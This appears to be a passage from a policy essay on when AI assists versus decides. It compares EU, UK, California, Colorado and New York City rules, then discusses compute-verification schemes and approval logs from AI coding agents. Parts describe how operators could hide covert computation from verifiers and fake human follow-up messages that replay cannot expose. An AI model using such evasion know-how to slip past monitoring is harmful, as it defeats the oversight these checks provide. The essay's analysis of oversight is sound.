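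The group's argument is plausible, but there is also a reasonable case for the Home Office's rule. Written reasons for rejections can expose prejudice or carelessness and help developers find faults in the system. However, the Home Office doesn't ask for reasons when officials accept a recommendation. The rule alone isn't enough to tell how many bad recommendations officials accept because of it, but one could find out by comparing similar cases before and after a change in the rule, much as Albright did in Kentucky.

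Blame can have the same effect as paperwork. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker for whom a mistake costs more if it went against the machine's recommendation. The lender can illustrate the idea. Let *f* be the officer's own estimate of the chance that an applicant will repay. Approving a loan that goes bad costs the officer *a*, and refusing a good one costs *b*. The officer does best to approve when the expected cost of approving, (1−*f*)*a*, is lower than the expected cost of refusing, *fb*. That happens when

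*f* > *a*/(*a*+*b*).

If both mistakes cost 1, the officer approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. (A real lender would set a much higher bar, since a default usually costs far more than a lost customer.)

Now suppose the officer's manager adds a penalty of 3 when a loan goes bad after the model recommended refusal. The officer's loss from that mistake rises from 1 to 4, so the chance of repayment required for approval rises to 4/(4+1), or 80%. If the officer thinks an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, the officer approves the loan when there is no recommendation but refuses it when the model recommends refusal. The officer may have read the whole file and still believe that the applicant will probably repay. This differs from automation bias because the recommendation changed the officer's decision by changing the consequences of a mistake.

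Suppose the officer places 40 of 100 applications between 50% and 80%. If an "approve" leaves the bar at 50% and a "refuse" raises it to 80%, the output alone decides those 40 cases, and dependence is 0.40. Without the manager's penalty, dependence would be zero, assuming the officer learns nothing about the applicants from the recommendation.

McLaughlin and Spiess discuss one remedy, which is to have the algorithm withhold some of its recommendations. The lender's model could recommend refusal for the weakest applications and approval for the strongest, and return nothing for those in between. The officer would then judge the middle group without the threat of extra blame, but would also lose any accurate information the model would have provided about those applicants.

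A manager could instead penalise a bad loan equally whether or not the model had recommended it, and the Home Office could require officials to give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. This would at least remove the incentive to click "accept" to avoid giving reasons, although an official with a long queue could paste the same sentence into every case.

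## How laws draw the line between assisting and deciding

A law that gives people rights against automated decisions needs a test for when a decision is automated. In all the laws compared here, the test depends on some fact beyond formal authority, such as what the reviewer did, how much the output counted, or what the developer meant the system to do. If formal authority were enough, the lender's manual would settle the question, because it names the loan officer as the decision-maker in both branches.

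The table gives that fact for each law and the likely result for the two branches. "Inside" means the law's special rules apply, which usually gives applicants extra rights and doesn't make the lending illegal. The table assumes each law covers this lender. It also treats New York City's law, which covers hiring and promotion, as if it covered loans.

| Law | Fact it turns on | Branch A | Branch B |
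|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Whether the decision rests solely on automated processing | Outside | Inside |
| EU AI Act, exception for systems with little influence | What the developer designed the system to do | Inside | Inside |
| UK data protection law since February 2026 | Whether a person was meaningfully involved | Outside | Inside |
| California's privacy rules | Whether a person understood the output, analysed it with other information and could change the decision | Outside | Inside |
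| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Whether the output was more than a minor factor and affected the outcome | Presumed inside, unless the lender proves otherwise | Inside |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | How much weight the output had against other criteria | Outside | Inside |

Most of the laws distinguish, at least in their wording, between AI that assists a decision and AI that makes one. Applying the distinction is harder, because someone has to find out which of the two is happening in a given case.

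### "Solely" automated decisions in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

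Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of Article 22, under which one click would take branch B outside the article. Their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) state that a firm can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Branch B's officer has the authority and perhaps the competence, but considers no data.

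The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held instead that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the bureau could say it hadn't decided anything and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

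This solves a real problem for the applicant but, oddly, it also makes a bureau's legal duties depend on what loan officers do with its scores. Suppose our lender buys its scores from a bureau instead of running its own model. Branch B draws strongly on them, so the bureau makes an automated decision each time it sends a score there. Branch A's officer reads the whole file and would often have reached the same view without the score, so the bureau may not be making a decision when it sends an identical score to branch A. The bureau does the same calculation both times and can't see how either branch uses the result.

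The court didn't say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. It worked from the German court's finding that, in almost all cases, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan. Such a figure is easy to collect, but it wouldn't distinguish the two branches in the earlier example. Branch A refused 290 of the 300 applicants marked "refuse", and branch B, which rejected one recommendation in 50 at random, would refuse about 294. A judge who saw only those totals might conclude that both branches draw strongly on the output. To tell them apart, the judge would need to know what the officers would have done with a different score.

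Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a program that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorts them into high, medium and low groups. A jobseeker's group affects the support they are offered. The country's data protection authority banned the program in 2020. The AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, largely because counsellors would make the final decision. In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling. It held that the program's result could itself be an automated decision if it decisively shaped what the counsellors did, and sent the case back for the lower court to determine whether it did.

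Judging a case by how far counsellors rely on the program, instead of by who has the last word, replaces the formal test with the causal one. This is better for jobseekers but difficult for the lower court to apply. Counsellors' instructions and training show how the AMS wanted them to use the program. An override rate would help only a little. In the Polish job centres, counsellors almost never changed a profile, but they chose many of the answers used to produce it.

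The EU's AI Act (2024) uses a similar phrase with a different effect. The Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing people's creditworthiness. A system on the list is exempt from that label if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify in four ways: by performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of work that a person has already completed, detecting departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing a human assessment, or doing preparatory work.

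A tool that converts payslips into a standard format might qualify for the exception. The lender's model wouldn't, because the exception never covers systems that profile people by evaluating personal characteristics such as their finances or reliability. Both branches therefore use a high-risk system, however carefully branch A's officer reads the files. The developer also has to make this assessment before putting the system on the market, so it has to judge the intended use. It can't know at that point whether one customer's staff will still be opening files two years later.

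### Human involvement in the UK and California

The UK copied Article 22 into its own law when it left the EU, and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article with new rules, in force since 5 February 2026. Firms can now generally make significant decisions by machine if they tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

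Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful. Branch B's click would not count as meaningful involvement, just as the hiring manager's glance at red-rated candidates did not in the ICO's case study.

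The UK's looser rule may make firms more honest about who decides. Under the EU's rule, a firm that can't use one of the three exceptions has a reason to keep a person approving the model's outputs and to insist that the person decides. A UK lender can openly let the model refuse loans and give applicants the safeguards. But those safeguards do little for applicants if the person who hears their challenge also accepts whatever the model outputs.

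California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, the rules apply only when a business uses a system to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. That means using the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a person must

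- know how to interpret and use the output,
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Branch B's officer could meet two of the three conditions, because a training course can teach the necessary knowledge and the lender's manual already gives the officer authority. Only the second condition depends on what the officer does with each file, so a regulator who suspects branch B would have to concentrate on that condition, for which certificates and job descriptions are weak evidence.

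The test also determines which protections applicants receive. A California business covered by the rules must generally either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. It must also tell them beforehand how it uses the output and what part a human plays. Applicants at branch A would get none of this under these rules, on the theory that the officer already protects them. That theory holds for a careful officer, but not for one who reads every file in light of the recommendation and always finds reasons for it. Such an officer meets all three conditions and still wouldn't catch the model's mistakes.

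A separate California law, SB 947, signed in September 2026, covers employers' use of automated systems in disciplining and dismissing workers. An earlier bill, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. It would also have required employers that relied *primarily* on one to have a human reviewer gather and review other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The second rule would have mattered more in practice, because few employers would admit to relying solely on a system.

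### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado's law starts with the output's influence on a decision rather than the human's involvement. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, passed in 2026, covers decisions about loans, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential government services. It applies to systems used to "materially influence" such a decision, which means that the output must be a "non-de minimis" factor, or one too large to ignore, and must affect the outcome.

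The law excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses, as well as tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. But Zweifel-Keegan points out that the verbs in the definition can cover a system that only guides or assists a decision. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, complained that this threshold is significantly lower than California's.

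A firm that uses a covered system must give notice of it. If a decision goes against someone, the firm has 30 days to explain the decision and the part the system played. The person can then ask for human review, which the firm must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The words "affects the outcome" come close to the causal test. Applied strictly, they would require evidence of what the officer would have done if the output had been different, which the lender's ordinary records don't contain. The state's Department of Law addressed this with a presumption that makes the firm responsible for producing the evidence.

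The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two versions for comment. Under both, a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about a person would be presumed to be a material influence if the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision and the outcome was consistent with it. An output that screened what the decision-maker saw would count too, so an employer couldn't avoid the presumption by having a program remove 360 applications before the manager looked.

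The versions differed in how a firm could rebut the presumption.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When the output is too minor to count | Its impact was only trifling, trivial or incidental | It was not a substantial factor, for example because independent factors played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence that helps the firm | The decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before the output was available, never viewed it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, the outcome was consistent with it, and the person had the authority and understanding to decide |

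According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, businesses would find Standard 2 easier to satisfy. The standards also require different evidence. The causal test requires evidence of what the output changed. An officer provides this directly by writing down "approve" before seeing the model's "refuse", and then either keeping or dropping that view. Standard 2 requires evidence that somebody deliberated. A lender could meet it with an officer who spent half an hour on each file, even if the officer's reasoning followed the recommendation every time.

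The department chose Standard 2 for its October draft and adopted final wording on 19 November. Staney (2026) quotes the adopted text in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters. A score or recommendation about a person, for instance, is now presumed to be a material influence if the "Deployer", the firm that uses the system, looked at it before or while deciding. The evidence that can rebut this presumption largely follows Standard 2, with a new requirement that the decision-maker "had the time reasonably necessary" for the review.

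One of the rule's examples resembles branch A. A hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at an AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

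Our lender would be in the same position. It could defend branch A's decisions if the officer's notes mention the payslips and bank statements, and if staffing records show that the officer had time to read them. It would have no such evidence for branch B. The requirement about time is especially useful because an outsider can check it with simple arithmetic. At the pace ProPublica reported, Cigna's doctors could hardly have met it.

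The list of rebuttal evidence also includes a decision that departs from the output. This is reasonable for a single case, since an output that the officer rejected didn't determine the result. But Branch B's random rejections would fall on about 14 of the 700 applicants whom the model recommended for approval, and the lender could use the departure from the model as evidence against their claims. The lender would then have its best evidence against the applicants whose refusals had the least reason behind them. Such evidence shouldn't be decisive, and the word "may" in the drafts suggests that it needn't be.

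### Objections from business and consumer groups

The main business objection is that a reviewer's agreement with the tool doesn't prove that the tool caused the decision. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". Crenshaw asked the department to drop the part about consistency and judge firms by the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent work.

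The point about evidence is correct, since agreement doesn't show deference. But a presumption determines who has to bring the proof, so it doesn't have to be good proof itself. The lender can keep notes, while a refused applicant can't find out whether the officer opened the file. If applicants had to prove influence, branch B would be as safe as branch A.

Crenshaw also argued that the rule seems to erase the incentive to conduct human review. This is less convincing, because an independent review is the main way to rebut the presumption. The extra work for careful firms is a better argument. Spending three more minutes documenting each of 300 refusals a week would take branch A's officer 15 hours, and the notes wouldn't improve the decisions. A lender might reasonably prefer to accept that the rule covers its model and send out the disclosures.

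Crenshaw also asked the department to confirm that tools applying criteria that people set in advance, such as an eligibility threshold, fall outside the law because they "exercise no discretion of their own". The argument has some merit, since a person did choose the threshold. The head of credit could use it to defend the rule of paying out automatically below a 2% chance of default. But it is strongest for a rule whose contents the firm knows and understands, such as a minimum income. If the threshold applies to a score from a complex model, the person chose only the number, and the model determines who falls on which side of it.

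Consumer groups thought the draft was too weak. In joint comments, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the rules a positive step, but EPIC's Kara Williams testified in October that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. Standard 2 partly supports this concern. A firm that rebuts the presumption takes its system outside the law for that decision, so the applicant loses the explanation and the right to ask for a review. The firm's evidence comes from its own files, and an employee can write "reviewed bank statements" without reviewing them.

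Neither side's predictions have been tested. According to Staney, the rules were adopted but not yet final in early December 2026, and a court order had put enforcement on hold. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued in April over the law that SB 26-189 replaced. The order lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and firms get 60 days to fix a violation. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, so lenders have reason to watch the case.

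### A reviewer who doesn't default to the output

Colorado's law has a second test, for the review that someone can request after a refusal. "Meaningful human review" requires a person who can approve, modify or override the decision, has training, and understands the output's purpose, limitations and main factors. The reviewer must also consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output".

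Those last words describe branch B's officer almost exactly. It is unusual for a legal definition to include a habit of mind. The words are also hard to apply to a single case, because "default" describes what a person does over many cases, or would have done with a different output. A reviewer who upholds one refusal might have defaulted to the output or might have agreed with it after careful thought.

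Crenshaw called the October draft's rules on this review more prescriptive than the law. By the Chamber's account, the law requires only a trained person with authority to override. That account leaves out the primary evidence and the ban on defaulting, the two conditions that branch B's officer would fail. Without them, the lender could meet the review requirement by asking the same officer to click "accept" a second time.

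In its August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, the Colorado Department of Law tried to turn the definition into a procedure. The draft defined a meaningful review as one that "could change the Adverse Outcome", which is nearly the opposite of rubber-stamping as defined here. Where feasible, the reviewer had to be someone who hadn't made the original decision and didn't work under the person who had. Managers couldn't steer the reviewer, and the firm had to protect them from retaliation. Automated systems couldn't assist in the review, and Staney reports that the adopted rules include the same ban.

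The draft also listed records to keep, including timestamps, the evidence available to the reviewer, and a written justification. The justification given to the applicant had to address that person's evidence and couldn't just repeat the system's general logic. This would make it riskier for the firm to paste the same sentence into every case, although somebody would still have to compare the letters to notice the repetition.

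One example in the draft fits poorly with the others. An automated system refuses a shopper's application for a store credit card at the checkout. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, but doesn't have to examine the underlying evidence. This check could catch a malfunction but not a threshold that makes no sense for this applicant, and it is hard to reconcile with a law that requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence. Cost may explain the example, since the right to review extends only as far as is commercially reasonable and a store card matters less than a home.

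In the draft's housing example, by contrast, a management company declines to renew a tenant's lease because of recorded violations. The tenant shows that investigators had cleared them of some of these. Checking the software would be useless because it never had that information, so the reviewer has to look at the tenant's evidence. Together, the two examples support the sensible principle that the kind of mistake alleged should determine the kind of review. That principle is hard to apply if an applicant does not know what went wrong.

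### Employers who judge their own case

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. Employers judge for themselves whether a tool fits this definition. If it does, they must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before use, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

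The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. They cover an employer that relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment. If an employer weights an AI score at 40%, an interview at 41% and a written test at 19%, the tool falls outside the law because the interview counts for more. But if most candidates interview about equally well, the score can still determine who gets the job.

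Many employers don't state how much weight each factor carries in a hiring decision. A manager who looks at a score, a CV and an interview note would struggle to say which mattered most, and may be tempted to give a convenient answer. Colorado would presume that the score mattered because the manager saw it. In New York, the employer decides whether the law covers its use of the score. If it decides the law doesn't apply, it doesn't have to publish anything or explain why.

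For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would, for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit.

An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may use one but have decided that its managers rely on it too little for the law to cover it, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell from a missing audit whether an employer is complying with the law or violating it. The study therefore doesn't show that most of these employers were breaking the law.

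The city's enforcement didn't resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in the law's first two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

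One would expect few complaints even if violations were common, since a rejected candidate usually can't tell that an employer used a tool, let alone how much weight it had. The state's auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The gap between one case and 17 is more serious, though the auditors were right to call their cases potential, because confirming them would require finding out what each employer's staff did with the scores.

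## Why records of computation cannot settle who decides

New York's auditors could have obtained every score those employers' tools produced and still not known how much weight the hiring managers gave those scores. An inspector with a perfect record of a model's computation would have the same problem, though the argument for this depends on a condition that often doesn't hold in real offices.

### The argument

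Let *R* be the full record of a system's inputs, weights and outputs, and assume that it is complete and that nobody has tampered with it. For each case, *y* is the output, *a* is the act, and *z* is whatever else affects the reviewer's choice, such as the contents of a tax return or a manager's instructions. Then

*a* = *h*(*y*, *z*),

where *h* stands for the way the reviewer gets from an output to an act.

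An officer who accepts every recommendation has *h*(*y*, *z*) = *y* and a dependence of 1. An officer who ignores the model and judges from the file alone has *h*(*y*, *z*) = *g*(*z*), where *g* is the officer's own judgement, and a dependence of 0. Branch A's officer reads both the recommendation and the file, so the act may depend on both *y* and *z*.

By the causal test, who decides depends on *h*. But the model produces *y* before the officer sees it, so putting a different officer at the desk can change *a* without changing anything in *R*. The rest follows quickly:

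1. Branches A and B have the same *R* but a different *h*.
2. A test of *R* is any procedure that takes *R* and returns a verdict, "adviser" or "decider".
3. The same procedure applied to the same *R* returns the same verdict for both branches.
4. The model is an adviser at branch A and the decider at branch B, so the verdict is wrong for one of them.

A cleverer test doesn't help, because step 3 applies to every test, including those that nobody has invented yet.

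Working with probabilities doesn't help either. Suppose an inspector initially puts the chance that a branch accepts everything unread at 30%. If *R* would look the same whether or not it does, studying *R* leaves the estimate at 30%. The inspector might learn something indirectly. If tests show that the model is hardly ever wrong, Aghion and Tirole's reasoning suggests that officers will check it less, and the inspector could raise the estimate to 50%. But the new estimate would be the same for both branches, because it is based on a prediction about officers in general.

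The argument holds only if acts don't feed back into the system. If the officer's reaction to one output becomes part of a later input, the two branches may leave different records. One pair of offices with the same *R* is enough to show that no test of *R* is always right, but it doesn't show that *R* is useless in most offices.

Switching to the formal test doesn't help the inspector, because legal rights aren't in *R* either. The lender could rewrite its manual to make the model's output final without changing any weight, input or output. The written instructions that developers give a model along with each case are a partial exception. If they include the sentence "a loan officer makes the final decision", that sentence is an input and belongs to *R*. But it only describes the arrangement, and the lender could dismiss every loan officer without changing it.

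*R* could supply part of the answer for the deliberative test. Whether software can weigh reasons depends partly on what happens inside the model, and the weights are evidence about that. The answer also depends on whether a loan officer weighed any reasons, which requires evidence about the officer.

### What compute verification could establish

Diplomats have good reasons to look at computation first. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations science brief, calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verifying what AI developers and operators do. It also explains that techniques for studying the inside of a model can't yet reliably verify for other parties how it works. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that inspectors can count and monitor.

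*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what a full inspection would involve. The operator of a data centre declares what it has used its chips for. The verifier then has to confirm that these computations took place as declared and followed the agreed rules, that the known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

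One way to collect the evidence is to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for this. It computes a *hash* of the traffic, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data but no longer matches if anyone alters them. The verifier keeps only the hashes. Later it picks some at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

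The next step is to replay the computation. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes that the verifier choose an output at random and ask the operator to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. It argues that the better the prediction, the less room an operator has to smuggle out the results of secret work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that replay can predict language model outputs to the last bit on four types of Nvidia chip, given the relevant details of the operator's hardware and software.

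Other methods, such as metering power, are less precise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers a verifier who reads a data centre's power use and reruns the declared work to measure how much energy it needs. The operator could still choose the number format and data for any hidden work, and the meter wouldn't show that choice, so some doubt remains even about how much computation took place.

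If all the technical problems were solved, the inspector could rerun each of the lender's 1,000 applications and get the same 700 approvals and 300 refusals, bit for bit. That would prove which model produced each output, and from which input. It wouldn't show what an officer did next, which is what *h* concerns.

Few of the people who design these systems claim that records of computation can settle who decides. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the thesis in a footnote, which says that running a model to find software vulnerabilities could be fine for a security researcher and misuse for a criminal, even if the content is the same, so context is crucial. Context is also crucial in the two branches, where it is how an officer treats a recommendation.

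Baker and colleagues consider only rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code. They count prompts and outputs as data, so these properties cover roughly what *R* contains. This scope includes the rule "The model must refuse to help design a pathogen" but excludes "A person must make the final decision", because the second rule is not about the model, data or code.

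*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper by one of the designers of the hashing device, makes a more ambitious claim. It calls for evidence detailed enough to identify every run of a model, and argues that a verifier with such evidence could in principle screen for any governance objective. One of the paper's sample rules is a counterexample. It would bar states from developing advanced AI that reasons in a form people can't read, or from putting such AI in charge of high-stakes decisions. Detailed records might well expose the unreadable reasoning, but whether the AI is in charge depends on *h*.

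Cankaya acknowledges that the purpose of a computation can be hard to define in a program, and suggests keeping the records so that better software can re-examine them later. That makes sense for a violation that today's software misses in the records, but it wouldn't help with the two branches, because their records don't differ.

States could make the rule verifiable by making it stricter. If they banned any output that recommends a nuclear launch, a verifier could check compliance by replaying samples. But the ban would forbid advice as well as decisions, and some governments might consider the advice valuable.

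Scale is also a problem, because Baker and colleagues concentrate on uses of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Processing a lender's 1,000 applications a week, or answering a few questions from a head of government during a crisis, would need a tiny fraction of that computation. Baker and colleagues think that devices that intercept network traffic and security features built into chips might also work for small deployments. Power meters probably wouldn't, because a small deployment's power use could fall within the margin of error.

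Their plan also includes whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. They suggest that whistleblowers could reveal whether most employees follow security practices that affect their daily work. An officer at branch B could likewise report that nobody opens the files, though this would be evidence about people, not chips. Harack and colleagues mostly set such methods aside, partly because hardware can examine computations in more detail and partly because talking to staff risks exposing more secrets. That is reasonable for a rule about training models, but staff know more about who decides than hardware can record.

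### When the computation asks a person

The argument assumed that the model finishes before the officer does anything. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to tell when that is true. It adapts the *oracle machine* from the theory of computation, a program that can pause and get an answer from an outside source, by making that source a person. A question to the person counts as a *real query* only if different answers could lead the program to different outputs.

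They use this to separate three set-ups, with a route-planning program as the example.

- **Trivial monitoring.** The person can stop the process but not otherwise affect it. The program proposes one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- **Endpoint action.** The program does its work and then asks one real query, and the answer becomes the result. It offers several routes, and the driver picks one.
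- **Involved interaction.** The program asks more than one real query, possibly without any fixed limit. The driver says, "I want to visit my sibling", and the program asks when, with whom and with what luggage. It might end up suggesting a train.

Our lender uses endpoint action at both branches. The officer chooses between approval and refusal after the model has finished running, so the choice does not change *R*.

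Trivial monitoring can leave even less evidence, as a 2018 crash shows. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed a pedestrian. An employee at the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes before the crash and had required nothing of the employee in that time. An attentive employee would also have left the wheel and brakes alone. The important fact was that the employee had been looking down for about six seconds before the impact, and the car's record of what it had detected on the road couldn't establish that.

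Involved interaction is different because the person's answers become inputs. Suppose branch A's officer types, "The March payslip covers only two weeks, so please recalculate", and the model changes its recommendation from refusal to approval. *R* now contains both the officer's message and the model's reply, which are good evidence that somebody compared the recommendation with the payslip. Branch B's record would contain nothing similar. In such an office, an inspector with only the model's logs could learn a good deal about who controls the result.

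A lack of follow-up messages proves much less, because an officer might read the whole file on paper, disagree with the model and change the decision without sending it another message. Likewise, the Polish jobseeker program's log wouldn't show how counsellors had chosen their answers.

Follow-up messages are also easy to fake. A program could send the model a plausible question about every tenth file, and replay wouldn't expose it, because replay checks only whether the recorded inputs produce the recorded outputs, not who wrote the inputs. The lender probably wouldn't bother to fake messages, but a government that had promised to keep people in charge of its weapons might.

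*R* can sometimes prove that a person had no influence through a particular channel. Chiodo and colleagues describe systems that ask for a person's judgement and then ignore the answer, and others that ask something pointless, such as what 1+1 equals. An inspector with the code could find where the program discards the answer. Proving that a person did have influence is harder. Chiodo and colleagues say it is fairly easy to show that there is a human in the loop, but not how much that human will really have to do.

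People's actions can also affect a model's later inputs without any conversation. If the lender sends the model an updated list of open loans every month, an inspector can use the list to identify which applicants got loans and calculate how often the officers followed the model. But like the lender's ordinary records, this wouldn't show whether the officers' decisions depended on the model's output.

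Finally, the logs supply the number of outputs for the time-per-case ceiling, though not the staffing records.

### Agents that ask for permission

AI agents are the hardest case for the argument, because some of their outputs are instructions to other software. An agent connected to the lender's payment system could send the money itself. If no person or program could stop the payment, *a* would equal *y* by design, and the record of the instruction would be nearly as good as a record of the act.

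More often, a person must approve at least some of an agent's actions, and the software logs the approvals. The best public figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. For a long time, it asked permission by default before each of these steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

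In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate at 97% and took it as a sign that many users click by reflex. As with override rates, the figure alone can't show this, since most commands are probably harmless. A comparison in the same article is better evidence. Users rejected only 3% of requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People evidently do object when they see a whole plan. However, a plan also gives users more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder, so some of the gap would exist even if they read everything.

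A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. These settings are evidence of delegation by rule. An inspector could read them directly, but would find them on the user's computer or in the agent's software, not in the model's weights.

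An earlier study shows how misleading one kind of trace can be. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anyone who counted only approvals would conclude that people supervise the agent less as they get used to it. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

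Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Inspectors can learn more from interruptions than from approvals, because users who interrupt often say what is wrong. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. A turn without an interruption is as ambiguous as the Uber employee's inaction, since the user may have watched every step or been away.

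The study also covered a situation much closer to the one in the argument, in which other companies build products that send requests to Anthropic's models over the internet. For these products, Anthropic has the weights, the inputs and the outputs, but usually not the customer's software. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the agents' actions had a human in the loop in some way. Checks by hand showed that its method sometimes found a human where there was none, so it treated its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. But it also warned that an agent that seems to act alone "may have human review downstream that we cannot observe". Nor could it tell whether the financial trades that some agents ordered had taken place.

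Some of this uncertainty arises because Anthropic, to protect privacy, had Claude classify the records instead of having people read them. But even a closer reading of the requests wouldn't reveal a review that took place in a customer's office. The company that runs the model has better access to *R* than a treaty inspector could expect, and it still can't tell how many of these actions a person reviewed.

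The timing of an agent's requests is an exception to the thesis. Suppose an agent asks to delete a database at 10:00:00 and receives confirmation of the deletion at 10:00:01. If the model's log includes those times, an inspector could rule out a careful review of that request from the log alone, because nobody can have spent more than a second on it after the agent made it. A gap of five minutes would prove little, because the user might have been doing something else. Even the one-second gap doesn't show whether somebody clicked quickly or the software approved the request automatically, and the user might have studied the whole plan beforehand.

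Claude Code's "auto mode", which Anthropic began making the default in August 2026, creates another exception. A second AI model, called a classifier, allows or blocks each action that could do serious harm. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The classifier's decisions are computations, so a record of them could show that an action went ahead without a person approving it individually. The computational record of approvals therefore becomes more complete as people delegate more approvals to the classifier.

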